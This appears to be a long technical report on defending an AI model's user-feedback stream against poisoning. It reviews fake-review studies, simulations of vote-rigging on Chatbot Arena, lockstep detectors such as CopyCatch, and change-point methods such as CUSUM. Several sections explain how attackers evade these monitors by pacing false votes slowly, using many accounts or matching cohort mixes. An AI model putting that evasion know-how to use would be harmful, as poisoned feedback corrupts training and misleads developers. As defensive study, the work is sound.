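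In one example from April and May 2013, 311 users posted fake reviews of one restaurant and 591 posted fake reviews of another 100 metres away, with 139 users in both groups. Li and colleagues suggest that spam groups sell their services to competing businesses. A burst of reviews across several products can therefore come from one group with several customers, so it is weak evidence of a broad change in opinion.

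### Fake praise timed to offset complaints

K C and Mukherjee (2016) present the strongest challenge to the idea that attacks are sudden in *On the Temporal Dynamics of Opinion Spamming*. They studied five years of Yelp reviews for 70 popular Chicago restaurants, comprising 40,694 reviews that Yelp had accepted and 6,095 that its filter had rejected, which they treated as fake. About three quarters of the rejected reviews were positive, so the study focused on promotion.

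The restaurants fell into three groups by when fake praise began. At 49 restaurants, it started about five months after the first review and continued to the end of the period. At 17 it started after about 14 months, and at the other four after about 30 months.

These curves need careful interpretation because K C and Mukherjee grouped restaurants by the running average of their fake positive ratings, which can stay level after the fake reviews stop. The number of reviews is more informative. The 4,465 fake positive reviews average about 64 per restaurant, or roughly one a month over five years, alongside about ten accepted reviews a month. An average can hide clusters, but these numbers make large bursts unlikely.

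K C and Mukherjee then compared fake praise with genuine ratings week by week. At some restaurants, fake praise increased after genuine ratings fell, a pattern they called buffered spamming. At others, it decreased after genuine ratings improved. These changes typically came within five weeks. Averaged over all restaurants, there was also a smaller correlation in which fake praise rose a week or two before genuine ratings fell. They suggest that some owners expected the drop.

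The evidence for a deliberate response is weaker than the significance tests imply. The examples came from restaurants where the pattern was most prominent, and both series were running averages, which change slowly and so can correlate strongly by chance. Still, some owners plausibly react to bad reviews by buying good ones.

An attacker who did this to the assistant could hide a real fall in approval. If honest approval fell from 70% to 69%, about 670 false up-votes a week would bring it back to 70%. If it fell to 66%, the attacker would need about 2,670. The developer would see the attack only in the number of votes. Korycki and Krawczyk's warning that attackers can cancel a system's adaptation to real change applies here.

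### Detectors that favour bursts

These studies contain many examples of bursts, partly because of how researchers and review sites find suspects.

| Study | How suspected fakes enter the record | Role of timing |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Arrivals and ratings change together | Required |
| Fei and colleagues | Reviewers appear in bursts and behave suspiciously | Required |
| Ye and colleagues | Several signals change abruptly, then people inspect the product | Required |
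| Li and colleagues | Dianping's filter, with more than 100 algorithms, flags the review | Unclear |
| K C and Mukherjee | Yelp's filter rejects the review | Unclear |

Fei and colleagues classified only reviewers who had appeared in a burst and written more than one review, which was 9% of the reviewers in their dataset. This excluded any spammer who posted only outside bursts.

Suppose that b is the true share of attacks that come in bursts, and that a detector catches a share c of those and a share d of the slower ones. The share of bursts among the attacks it catches is:

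bc / (bc + (1 − b)d)

If half of all attacks come in bursts, and a detector catches 80% of those but only 10% of the rest, bursts will make up 89% of the attacks it records. If only a fifth of attacks come in bursts, they will still make up 67% of the record. A developer who trains a new detector on that record will teach it to look mainly for bursts.

Commercial filters reduce this problem if they use evidence unrelated to timing, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that Yelp's filter may rely more on behaviour than on text. Li and colleagues point out that Yelp also hides short or low-quality reviews, which may be genuine. K C and Mukherjee defend the filter by showing that the rejected reviews made a restaurant's future ratings and popularity harder to predict, but careless genuine reviews could have the same effect.

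Dianping has a complaints process, and its chief technology officer has claimed the filter is about 95% accurate. Li and colleagues treat the rarity of complaints as a reason to trust the labels. But people complain when the filter removes their reviews, so the complaint rate doesn't measure how many fakes it misses, and a patient attacker's reviews are most likely to be among those.

Better evidence would come from fakes identified without using their timing. K C and Mukherjee mention confessions and sting operations, though they consider both impractical on a large scale. A researcher who bought fake votes for a test account, for instance, would know which votes were fake and could record how quickly the seller delivered them.

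The review studies show that many attacks come in bursts, but they don't reliably estimate what proportion do. They also show that some campaigns lasted for months, and the Yelp data suggest that fake reviews arrived at a rate of about one a month.

### How many votes it takes to move a leaderboard

Past attacks show what attackers have done with the methods they had. Simulations can show how many false votes an attacker needs, which determines how slowly they can work and still succeed.

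Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one, after which the site reveals the names. It then gives each model a score Q using the Bradley-Terry model, which treats the probability that model i beats model j as:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(Qᵢ − Qⱼ)/s))

Here s sets the scale of the scores. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes it has collected.

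Hiding the models' names is supposed to stop visitors from favouring one. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers to test how well this protects the rankings in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). They collected 50 answers from each model to the same prompt and trained a simple classifier on the words used. With well-chosen prompts, it could recognise a target model's answers with more than 95% accuracy. An attacker can submit those prompts, vote for the target whenever it appears and otherwise leave without voting.

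Huang and colleagues simulated the attack offline, using about 1.7 million past votes. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 false votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model to first took 3,127. Moving the 129th-ranked model up four places took only 381, because fewer people had voted on low-ranked models.

The attacker has to send far more prompts than votes because the site usually selects two models other than the target. The 696 votes required 45,000 prompts, or about 65 per vote.

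*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vote between two other models can still help the target model, because the scores depend on one another. If the target has often beaten model X, a win for X against another model raises the target's score too. An attacker who can recognise every model can therefore cast a useful vote almost every time.

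In simulations with 20,000 false votes, this strategy raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can improve a ranking, although their average was about 2,000 votes per place gained. They count every prompt as a vote, so their vote totals are comparable to Huang and colleagues' prompt totals.

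### The same votes over six months

Both teams' simulations show how many votes an attacker needs, but don't specify whether those votes arrive overnight or over half a year. The table below divides Huang and colleagues' totals over three periods, with the number of prompts in brackets.

| Change in rank | All in one day | Per day for 30 days | Per day for 182 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 (18,000) | 11 (600) | 2 (99) |
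| Second to first | 696 (45,000) | 23 (1,500) | 4 (247) |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 (206,000) | 104 (6,867) | 17 (1,132) |
| 129th to 125th | 381 (24,000) | 13 (800) | 2 (132) |

The assistant receives about 2,860 votes on an average day. Adding 696 false votes in one day would increase that day's total by 24%, which a simple chart would show. Spread over 30 days, the same votes would add about 160 a week, close to the 140 by which an ordinary week's total varies if every vote is independent. Over six months, they would add 27 a week. If honest votes arrive in groups, as in the earlier example where the weekly total varied by 450, even the one-month attack would be well within the usual range.

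Prompts are harder to hide than votes. An attacker who needs four votes a day to reach first place in six months must send about 247 prompts a day, most of which lead to no vote, so a site that records abandoned contests has much more data to examine than one that stores only votes.

A longer attack also has to compete with more honest votes. Min and colleagues tested this by adding up to 100,000 of them to the simulation. When the number rose from 20,000 to 100,000, the attacker lost no more than one place under any strategy, so waiting appears to weaken an attack only slightly on a leaderboard like this.

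### Limits on accounts favour patience

Huang and colleagues estimate the price of an attack as:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier

N is the number of actions, such as prompts, and m is the number each account may take. The brackets indicate rounding up to a whole number of accounts. Without defences, the attacker needs only one account, and almost the only expense is the classifier, which costs at most $440.

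Requiring logins makes each account more expensive, and limits on use reduce m, the number of prompts each account can send. But if the limit applies per day, m grows with the length of the attack. Suppose each account may send 20 prompts a day and the attacker needs 45,000. The attacker would need 2,250 accounts to finish in one day, 75 to finish in 30 days, and 13 to finish in six months. A daily limit protects well against a burst, but it makes a slow attack much cheaper than a fast one. A limit on each account's total influence would not have this weakness.

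Another defence is to require a new prompt each time. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a classifier for each prompt would cost about $2.20, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. However, Min and colleagues found that their classifier still worked well enough on prompts it was not trained on, so an attacker might avoid most of that expense.

Both teams also tested defences that examine how an account votes, regardless of when it votes. One defence compares an account's choices with those of ordinary users and flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated honest histories look as unusual. This catches an attacker who votes at random whenever the target is absent, but an attacker who follows the public rankings in those contests looks normal. Huang and colleagues suggest showing visitors slightly altered rankings, so that anyone who copies them will make recognisable mistakes. Larger alterations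 make attackers easier to catch but make the public rankings less accurate.

Min and colleagues had mixed success with other filters. Suspending accounts that repeat the same choice 100 times removed about 80% of the gain from a simple attack, but random choices avoid that rule. When they discarded every loss by a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, their own strategies still gained six or seven places. That filter also removes honest upsets, because a model that wins 70% of its contests genuinely loses the other 30%.

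When Huang and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, Chatbot Arena said it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and a system for detecting malicious users, so crude attacks may have failed or never happened. But the site could have missed an attack of only a few false votes a day, which would be among the hardest to notice.

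### When an attacker has reason to hurry

Reviewers have reasons to post quickly that don't always apply to people who vote on a model's answers. Ye and colleagues suggest that some spammers want to fill a product's page of latest reviews or promote a new feature. Those reviews are most valuable in the week they appear. Other users usually don't see a false vote on an assistant's answer, and the vote matters only if it reaches the training data.

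The attacker's best schedule therefore depends on how the developer uses feedback. The Bradley-Terry scores on Chatbot Arena weight old and new votes equally, so an attacker can build up influence gradually. The same is true when a developer pools votes before training, as in *LLM Hypnosis*. In six months of the assistant's pooled feedback, 696 false votes would make up 0.13%, regardless of when the attacker cast them.

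If the assistant retrained every five hours, as in the earlier example, 696 false votes could dominate a single batch, but spread over six months, they would average less than one per batch. The effect of each vote might then fade before the next arrived, or the effects might accumulate. The Arena simulations cannot show which would happen, because they recalculate a ranking from stored votes and never retrain a model.

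## Choosing which series to monitor

To monitor a feedback stream, a developer has to turn it into series, each with one number per hour, day or week. The choice matters because a change that is obvious in one series can be invisible in another. For example, an attacker who casts both up-votes and down-votes to keep the assistant's approval at 70% still increases the number of votes.

### Five series from one stream

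| Series | Preference drift | Attack | Product change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of votes | Little change, unless unhappy users vote more | Rises, quickly or slowly | Can jump if an update moves the buttons or attracts users |
| Share positive | Follows opinion | Moves the attacker's way, or stays level if the attacker mixes votes | Can jump on release day |
| Share of votes from new accounts | Little change | Rises, unless the attacker uses old or stolen accounts | Rises after a launch in a new country |
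| Gaps between one account's votes | Little change | Become short or regular if a script votes | Change for everyone if the buttons appear more or less often |
| Lockstep (accounts voting on the same things at the same times) | Little change, except during a protest | Rises if the same accounts share several targets | Rises briefly if many users meet the same faults |

Each of these tendencies has exceptions. For some series, a change is suspicious in only one direction. Ye and colleagues ignored a rise in the variety of a product's ratings but treated a fall as a possible sign of spam, because paid reviewers tend to give similar scores. Checking only one direction avoids some false alarms.

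Vote counts are more useful when the developer counts up-votes and down-votes separately and also records how many answers users saw. If users see a quarter more answers, votes should also grow by about a quarter, so a rise in votes without a rise in answers needs another explanation.

To measure the share of feedback from new accounts, the developer must decide when to start counting an account's age. Ye and colleagues counted from a reviewer's first review, so an account registered years ago and left idle would still count as new when it first posted. Their score also declines smoothly with age, whereas a fixed limit of 30 days would let an attacker wait until day 31. Neither choice helps against the "raised" accounts on Dianping, which had built up a normal history before they posted fake reviews.

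Gaps are most informative within a single account or a small group. The assistant receives a vote every 30 seconds on average, so gaps across the whole stream mostly reflect volume. Ye and colleagues sorted gaps into bins that roughly double in width and calculated their entropy, a measure of variety:

H = −Σ p_b log₂ p_b

Here p_b is the share of gaps in bin b. If a script votes once an hour, every gap falls in the same bin and H is 0. If the gaps are spread evenly over eight bins, H is 3. An attacker can raise the entropy by adding random pauses. An account with three votes has only two gaps, which is too few to judge.

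### How wide to make the time bins

A time bin is the period over which the developer adds up votes. The table compares two invented attacks on the assistant, one that adds 250 votes in a single hour and one that adds 250 a week for ten weeks. The last two columns show the extra votes in a bin divided by the amount the bin's total usually varies, assuming independent votes and even traffic.

| Bin | Ordinary votes | Usual variation | 250 votes in one hour | 250 votes a week for ten weeks |
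|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 119 | 11 | 23 | 0.1 |
| Day | 2,857 | 53 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Week | 20,000 | 141 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Ten weeks | 200,000 | 447 | 0.6 | 5.6 |

A developer needs more than one bin width, because the burst is obvious in hourly bins but can't be seen in weekly ones, while the slow attack becomes clear only over ten weeks. Overlapping bins also help, since a burst that crosses a boundary would otherwise be split between two bins.

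Series with few votes need wider time bins than series with many. In their *HoloScope* paper on finding fraudulent ratings, Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos criticised detectors that use one bin width for every product, because attacks may not stand out in those bins. HoloScope chooses each product's bin width from that product's data, with finer bins for popular products. Hourly bins could suit the assistant's total votes, but a subject that receives 100 votes a week would have no votes in most hours.

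The retraining schedule also limits how wide the bins can be. If the assistant retrains every five hours, it will have trained on about 33 batches by the time a weekly bin closes.

### Correcting for daily and weekly cycles

People use software at regular times. Suppose the assistant receives 3,320 votes on each weekday and 1,700 on each weekend day, or 20,000 a week. A Sunday with 2,300 votes is below the daily average of 2,857 but 35% above a normal Sunday.

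A simple correction is to compare each bin with the same hour or day in earlier weeks. For a Sunday, the developer could subtract the median of the last eight Sundays and monitor the difference. A median is safer than a mean because one past burst barely affects it. Approval may need the same correction if people bring work tasks on weekdays and casual questions at weekends. Weekly bins avoid the problem because each contains every day of the week, though holidays still disturb them.

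The correction can also hide an attack. If someone adds 600 votes every Sunday, after five weeks most of the eight Sundays in the comparison include those votes, so they no longer make a Sunday's count stand out from the median.

Even so, removing the cycle gives attackers less room. Liu and colleagues calculated how quickly an attacker can cast N votes without making the count rise or fall more steeply than it normally does. The fastest such attack has a triangular shape, climbing at the steepest normal rate S₁ and then falling at the steepest normal rate S₂. With bins of width Δt, it takes:

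τ = √(2NΔt(S₁ + S₂) / (S₁S₂))

Suppose the assistant's hourly count normally changes by up to 20 votes from one hour to the next. An attacker could add 696 votes in about 12 hours without exceeding that rate. If correcting for the daily cycle reduces the normal changes to at most 5 votes, the same attack takes about 24 hours. This is only a modest obstacle, because the time needed grows with the square root of the number of votes. Four times as many votes take only twice as long, so limiting how fast the count can change mainly stops attackers who need to act quickly.

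### Recording the version and the task

With every vote, developers should record the task type and the version of the model that wrote the answer. Otherwise, they cannot later tell a change in users from a change in what those users were judging.

Recording the type of task lets the developer correct for changes in the mix of tasks. In the earlier example, which had two types of task, such a change lowered approval from 70% to 68%. If the developer calculates approval separately for each type and always weights the two equally, the result stays at 70%. The weights should come from a fixed period, because if they followed the current mix, changes in the mix would affect the result again.

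Recording the version is less useful when versions are short-lived. A model that lasts five hours collects about 600 votes, and the next one may behave differently. The developer can instead keep some users, say 5% of traffic, on one old model. They supply about 1,000 votes a week, and a change in their approval cannot come from an update to the model. The drawbacks are that these users get an older model and the series is noisier. Chance typically moves the approval of 1,000 votes by 1.4 points, compared with 0.3 for the full 20,000.

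### Splitting a shift between cohorts

Dividing votes by cohort can show where a shift comes from. Suppose the assistant receives 18,000 votes from old accounts and 2,000 from new ones each week, and 70% of each cohort's votes are positive. An attacker then casts 5,000 up-votes from new accounts. The table compares this with a week in which users become happier.

| | Ordinary week | Planted votes | Genuine rise |
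|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from old accounts | 18,000 | 18,000 | 18,000 |
| Positive share, old accounts | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| Votes from new accounts | 2,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| Positive share, new accounts | 70% | 91.4% | 76% |
| Positive share, all accounts | 70% | 76% | 76% |

The overall figure is the same in both cases. To separate them, let w be a cohort's share of all votes and p its positive share. The overall change is then:

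change = Σ w̄ · Δp + Σ p̄ · Δw

Each sum runs over the cohorts, Δ means the change from before to after, and a bar means the average of the before and after values. The first sum measures changes in approval within cohorts, and the second measures changes in the cohorts' shares of the vote. Using averages makes the two parts add up exactly to the total change. With the old shares and approval rates instead, 3.9 of the 6 points in the attack would belong to neither part.

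In the genuine rise, the cohorts' shares stay the same, so the whole change happens within the cohorts. Old accounts contribute 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 points and new accounts contribute 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points.

In the attack, old accounts contribute nothing to the first sum. New accounts average 19% of the votes and their approval rises by 21.4 points, which contributes 4.1 points. The other 1.9 points come from the change in shares, as new accounts grow from 10% to 28% of the votes and approve more often than old ones.

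This pattern is a reason to look at the new accounts, but it doesn't prove an attack. A successful launch could bring in thousands of enthusiastic newcomers and produce the same figures.

An attacker can also avoid the pattern by matching the mix of old and new accounts. If 4,500 of the planted votes come from old accounts and 500 from new ones, approval rises to 76% in both groups, and the decomposition matches that of the genuine rise. Only the number of votes would look odd, at 25,000 instead of 20,000. Also splitting accounts by country, language or subscription makes matching harder, because the attacker has to imitate a mix that outsiders can't see.

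### One subject among two hundred

An attack on a single subject is hard to see in any overall figure. Suppose votes on the assistant's answers cover 200 subjects, with 100 votes each, and an attacker adds 60 up-votes on one of them. Approval for that subject rises from 70% to 81%, while overall approval rises from 70% to 70.1%.

Monitoring each subject separately adds false alarms with every extra series. If an alarm sounds whenever a series moves more than 2.6 times its usual variation, chance alone would trigger it in about 1% of weeks, or about once every 100 weeks for a single series. Two hundred series would together produce about two false alarms a week.

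To get back to one false alarm in 100 weeks for the whole set, the developer would have to raise the limit to about 4.1 times the usual variation. The attacked subject's rise in approval is only 3.1 times what chance typically produces in 160 votes, so it would not exceed the new limit. The subject's vote volume would still stand out in this example, but not if the attacker spread the 60 votes over four weeks.

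How strict the alarm limits should be depends on how many false alarms the developer has time to investigate. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) measures the expected time until a chosen number of false alarms, which can be more than one. A team able to check several alarms a month could set its limits by the expected time to the fifth false alarm rather than the first, and so stay more sensitive to small attacks.

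Another option is to combine evidence from all the series. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared six ways of doing this on 100 simulated series. They kept the total size of the change the same but varied whether it affected 1, 25, 50 or 100 series. When it affected only one, methods that give little weight to weak signals, which are mostly noise, detected it fastest. When the change affected more series, that advantage shrank, and a method that pools many small shifts did increasingly well.

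The developer therefore needs different detectors for a narrow attack and a broad change in taste, and does not know in advance which will occur. Halme and Koivunen suggest running one of each side by side, but leave the analysis of such combinations to future research. Their simulations used sudden changes and well-behaved random noise, so changes in real votes would probably be harder to detect.

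### Lockstep detection with CopyCatch

None of the series so far uses the fact that attackers tend to reuse accounts. In *CopyCatch*, Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013) described a system Facebook used to find fake Likes on its Pages, the profiles of businesses and public figures. They reasoned that accounts are hard to obtain, so an attacker must reuse the same few for many customers.

CopyCatch searches for at least n users who all liked the same m Pages, with each Page's Likes falling inside a short window of width 2Δt. The windows for different Pages can be months apart. Real groups are untidy, so a user needs to match only a share ρ of the Pages. Finding the largest such group exactly is impractical at Facebook's size. The system instead starts from many random points and improves each one:

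1. Pick one Like at random and note its Page and time.
2. Find other users who liked that Page at about the same time. There may be many, so take a sample.
3. See which other Pages these users liked close together, and keep the m Pages that most of them share.
4. Move the centre of each Page's window to the average time of the group's Likes.
5. Search all users again for those who match enough of the m windows, and return to step 3. Stop after a fixed number of rounds or when the group no longer changes.

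Most searches from random starting points find nothing, because people who liked one Page in the same week usually have little else in common. When a search starts inside an attack, it finds more of the attackers with each round.

Beutel and colleagues gave example limits of 20 users, 5 Pages and one week, but kept Facebook's real settings secret. Under the example limits, an attacker with 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages to promote might put as many accounts as possible on each Page in turn. All 1,000 accounts could like the first four Pages, but only 19 could like each of the other 96 without forming a forbidden group. The attacker would get 5,824 quick Likes instead of 100,000. After that, each Page could gain fewer than 20 a week. Waiting a few months would not reset the limit, because each Page has its own window.

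The calculation assumes that CopyCatch finds every group that meets the definition. It also covers only this simple strategy, because finding the most damaging way to arrange the Likes is an unsolved mathematical problem.

In February 2013, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had found, and concluded that all 22 involved deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. Thirteen came from malicious browser extensions, and the other four from malware, stolen passwords or social engineering. Most of the groups seem to have used real people's accounts, which a monitor based on account age could easily miss. The investigation didn't cover attacks that CopyCatch failed to find. In tests with artificial data, CopyCatch caught nearly all the attackers in groups larger than the size limit, but groups exactly at the limit were hard to spot in a single run.

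The number of accounts acting in lockstep can be monitored as a series. Over about three months, Beutel and colleagues plotted how many users each run of their detector caught and saw a general decline.

### What defeats lockstep detection

CopyCatch is harder to apply to an assistant than to Facebook, where thousands of people can like the same Page. Each user of an assistant votes on answers in their own conversations, so the developer would have to group answers by subject or similar wording. If the groups are too broad, many honest users will appear to act together, for example because they all asked about tax in the same week. If the groups are too narrow, attackers can separate their votes by rewording their prompts.

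Repeated votes also cause problems. A user can like a Page only once, and *The Art of Social Bots* (2019) notes that CopyCatch cannot handle other kinds of action. A later system, SynchroTrap, can compare accounts that repeat an action, and another, LockInfer, looks for groups whose targets overlap only partly.

Some attacks contain no lockstep. A lockstep detector with a minimum of five subjects would miss 250 accounts that each vote once on the same falsehood. It would also miss a single account that casts a few hundred votes, which was enough for the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*.

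Attackers with many accounts can reduce the overlap in what those accounts rate. Liu and colleagues give the example of a seller who uses n accounts to provide 200 ratings per product, so that each account rates on average 200/n of the products. With 200 accounts, each rates every product, but with 20,000, each rates only 1% of them, and two accounts rarely rate the same product. Liu and colleagues also point out that CopyCatch ignores how votes are distributed within its time window, so it treats a one-hour burst the same as votes spread evenly over a week.

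The best evidence on how sellers behave comes from *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2017). In 2014, the researchers created empty Facebook Pages, asked visitors not to like them, and bought Likes from four sellers, so they had strong grounds to treat the Likes as fake without relying on their timing. Three sellers delivered in bursts lasting about two hours. The fourth, BoostLikes, delivered 621 Likes steadily over 15 days, much like Facebook's own advertising campaigns. It charged $190, while the other orders that arrived cost at most $95. A month later, Facebook had closed one of the accounts BoostLikes used, compared with 9, 20 and 44 for the other sellers.

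Ikram and colleagues then tested a general algorithm that groups accounts by the Pages they like. On one of the fast campaigns, 98% of the accounts it flagged were fake. On BoostLikes, it flagged every fake account but also 588 of 606 ordinary ones, so only 47% of the flagged accounts were fake. The BoostLikes accounts had also liked popular Pages, such as the one for the *Fast & Furious* films, so they resembled ordinary accounts. This was not a full test of CopyCatch, because the researchers lacked detailed times for the accounts' other Likes and told the algorithm to form exactly two groups.

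Slow delivery alone would probably not have protected BoostLikes. Its 621 Likes in 15 days is about 290 a week on one Page, far above the 19 in Beutel and colleagues' example. To escape detection under those limits, its accounts would also have had to avoid liking the same four other Pages together. They had liked a median of 63 Pages, compared with medians of at least 1,200 for the other sellers' accounts.

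Hooi, Shin and colleagues, in *Graph-Based Fraud Detection in the Face of Camouflage*, designed an algorithm to resist this kind of camouflage, and found a group of more than 4,000 suspicious accounts on Twitter. Most had posted tweets showing that they used services that sell followers. Ikram and colleagues used a classifier based on accounts' posts, which identified at least 93% of the sellers' accounts with few false positives. An assistant's developer could examine prompts in a similar way, since accounts that spread their votes over months may still need to ask about the same falsehood.

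## Running a change-point detector on feedback

A weekly limit applies to each week separately. If approval rises from 70% to 70.6% and stays there, a typical week exceeds the normal rate by only about twice the usual variation, and most developers would ignore it, but ten such weeks in a row would be hard to explain by chance. A change-point detector adds up this evidence vote by vote and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

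Two numbers measure how well a detector works. The false-alarm interval is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the average time, or number of votes, between a change and the alarm it causes. Lowering the threshold shortens both, so the developer has to decide how many false alarms to accept in exchange for faster detection.

### Scoring votes with CUSUM

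CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. The developer chooses a baseline, here 70% approval, and a change to look for, such as a rise to 75%. Each vote then receives a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely that vote would be after the change than before it:

up-vote: ln(0.75 / 0.70) = +0.069

down-vote: ln(0.25 / 0.30) = −0.182

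CUSUM adds the scores but never lets the total fall below zero. Ren, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *Quickest Change Detection in Adaptive Censoring Sensor Networks*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this one:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + score of vote n), starting from S₀ = 0

Three up-votes bring the sum to 0.207, and a down-vote then cuts it to 0.025. Another down-vote would make it negative, so the detector sets it to zero instead. The detector raises an alarm when the sum reaches the threshold h.

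While approval stays at 70%, the sum loses 0.0064 per vote on average and rarely gets far from zero. At 75% it gains 0.0062 per vote on average and climbs. The average change is zero at 72.5% approval. Without the floor at zero, an ordinary week would lower the sum by about 128, and a real rise in approval would have to make up that loss before it could cause an alarm. The floor also helps date a change, because the last time the sum was zero is an estimate of when the climb began.

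This detector detects only rises. To detect falls as well, the developer can run a second CUSUM that compares 70% with 65%. The pair will produce about twice as many false alarms as either one alone.

### Why a longer false-alarm interval costs little

When approval has not changed, a chance run of up-votes can still raise the sum to the threshold. Each extra unit of threshold makes such a run about 2.7 times rarer, so the false-alarm interval grows exponentially with the threshold. The delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to the threshold, because the sum rises at a steady average rate after the change. The delay therefore grows as the logarithm of the false-alarm interval.

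The mathematician Gary Lorden proved this in 1971. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, restate his result for a very long false-alarm interval γ:

delay ≈ ln γ / D(q₁‖q₀)

Here q₀ is the distribution of votes before the change and q₁ the distribution after it. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how easy the two are to tell apart. It equals the average score of a vote after the change:

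D = 0.75 × ln(0.75 / 0.70) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 / 0.30) = 0.0062

For small changes, D is close to m²/2, where m is the shift divided by the standard deviation of one vote. Halving the shift therefore makes the delay roughly four times as long.

Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, which for CUSUM is when the sum is at zero as the change occurs. George Moustakides later proved that no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay for the same false-alarm interval. His proof assumes that votes are independent and that the approval rates before and after the change are known exactly.

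### How many votes the assistant needs

Lorden's formula is accurate only for extremely long false-alarm intervals. A better estimate for the assistant comes from treating the running sum as Brownian motion, a random path that moves continuously instead of jumping at each vote. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, give the exact formulas for that case:

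false-alarm interval = (2/m²)(eʰ − h − 1)

delay = (2/m²)(e⁻ʰ + h − 1)

Suppose the developer accepts one false alarm per million votes, or about one every 50 weeks, and wants to detect a rise from 70% to 75%.

1. The standard deviation of one vote is √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.458, so m = 0.05 / 0.458 = 0.109 and 2/m² = 168.
2. The false-alarm interval requires eʰ − h − 1 = 1,000,000 / 168 = 5,952, which gives h = 8.69.
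3. The delay is 168 × (0.0002 + 8.69 − 1), or about 1,290 votes.

The assistant collects that many votes in about 11 hours. For a rise to 71%, 2/m² is 4,200 and h is 5.50, so the delay is about 18,900 votes, or six and a half days. Lorden's formula gives 2,240 and 57,700 votes for these two delays. The table repeats the Brownian calculation for other cases, with a separate CUSUM tuned to each rise.

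| Approval rises from 70% to | One false alarm per 100,000 votes (5 weeks) | Per million votes (50 weeks) | Per 10 million votes (almost 10 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 910 | 1,290 | 1,680 |
| 72% | 3,800 | 6,160 | 8,570 |
| 71% | 9,970 | 18,900 | 28,500 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detecting a rise to 75% by only about 390 votes. The size of the change matters far more, since detecting a rise to 71% takes about 15 times as many votes as detecting a rise to 75%.

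If the assistant retrained every five hours, it would have trained on two batches before the alarm for 75% and about 32 before the alarm for 71%. CUSUM is the fastest possible detector under these conditions, so no other algorithm would remove this gap.

Brownian motion approximates the votes well here. Replacing m²/2 with the exact divergences for votes gives delays of about 1,260 and 18,800. The assumption that the votes are independent matters much more than this approximation.

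### Page-Hinkley, ADWIN, Bayesian detection and e-detectors

CUSUM needs to know the normal approval rate and the size of the change. Other detectors ask for different information.

| Detector | What the developer supplies | What it assumes | What it does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Baseline, size of change, threshold | Independent votes | Detects a specified change fastest |
| Page-Hinkley | Tolerance, threshold | Independent votes with a steady average before the change | Runs simply when the baseline is unknown |
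| ADWIN | Sensitivity | Independent votes | Keeps as much recent data as still applies |
| Bayesian online detection | Model of the votes, expected frequency of changes | Independent votes between changes | Estimates when the change happened |
| E-detector | Highest normal approval, size of change | Expected approval, given past votes, stays at or below that level | Guarantees the false-alarm interval without a full model |

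Page-Hinkley is a form of CUSUM. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that quality-control researchers cite Page, while researchers who study drift in data streams more often refer to the Page-Hinkley test. Page-Hinkley adds up how far each observation lies above the average, minus a small tolerance. If the average is 70% and the tolerance is 2.55 percentage points, it is the same as the CUSUM above on a different scale, and the alarm threshold is 34.6 instead of 8.69. The practical difference is that Page-Hinkley usually estimates the average from the stream.

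Some papers on drift state that Page-Hinkley requires normally distributed data. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* disputes this, because statisticians have developed CUSUM procedures for many other distributions, including distributions for discrete data such as votes.

CUSUM settings copied from another application can cause false alarms. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, a 2025 comparison for wireless networks, used a tolerance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50. On the assistant's votes, coded as 1 and 0, those settings would cause a false alarm about every 11 days, even with a perfectly known baseline.

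ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent votes and compares the average of its older part with that of its newer part. If the averages differ by more than a limit, it reports a change and drops the older votes. The window grows while approval is stable and shrinks after a change, so the developer doesn't have to specify a baseline or the size of the change. The drawback is that the baseline moves. Korycki and Krawczyk also describe two relatives of ADWIN. SEED compresses the stable parts of the window to reduce computation, and STEPD applies a standard test for whether two proportions are equal, which suits thumbs-up votes well.

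Bayesian online change-point detection estimates how long ago the last change occurred. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, use "run" to mean the time since then. With each vote, the current run either grows by one or ends and starts again from zero. The method tracks the probability of every possible run length:

P(rₜ, votes so far) = Σ P(rₜ | rₜ₋₁) × P(new vote | rₜ₋₁, earlier votes) × P(rₜ₋₁, earlier votes)

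The sum covers all run lengths before the new vote. For example, the last change may have come 1,000 votes ago, with 700 up-votes since, or 50 votes ago, with 45 up-votes since. If every approval rate was equally plausible at the start of a run, the probability that the next vote is an up-vote is 70% for the longer run and about 88% for the shorter one. Another up-vote therefore shifts belief towards the more recent change.

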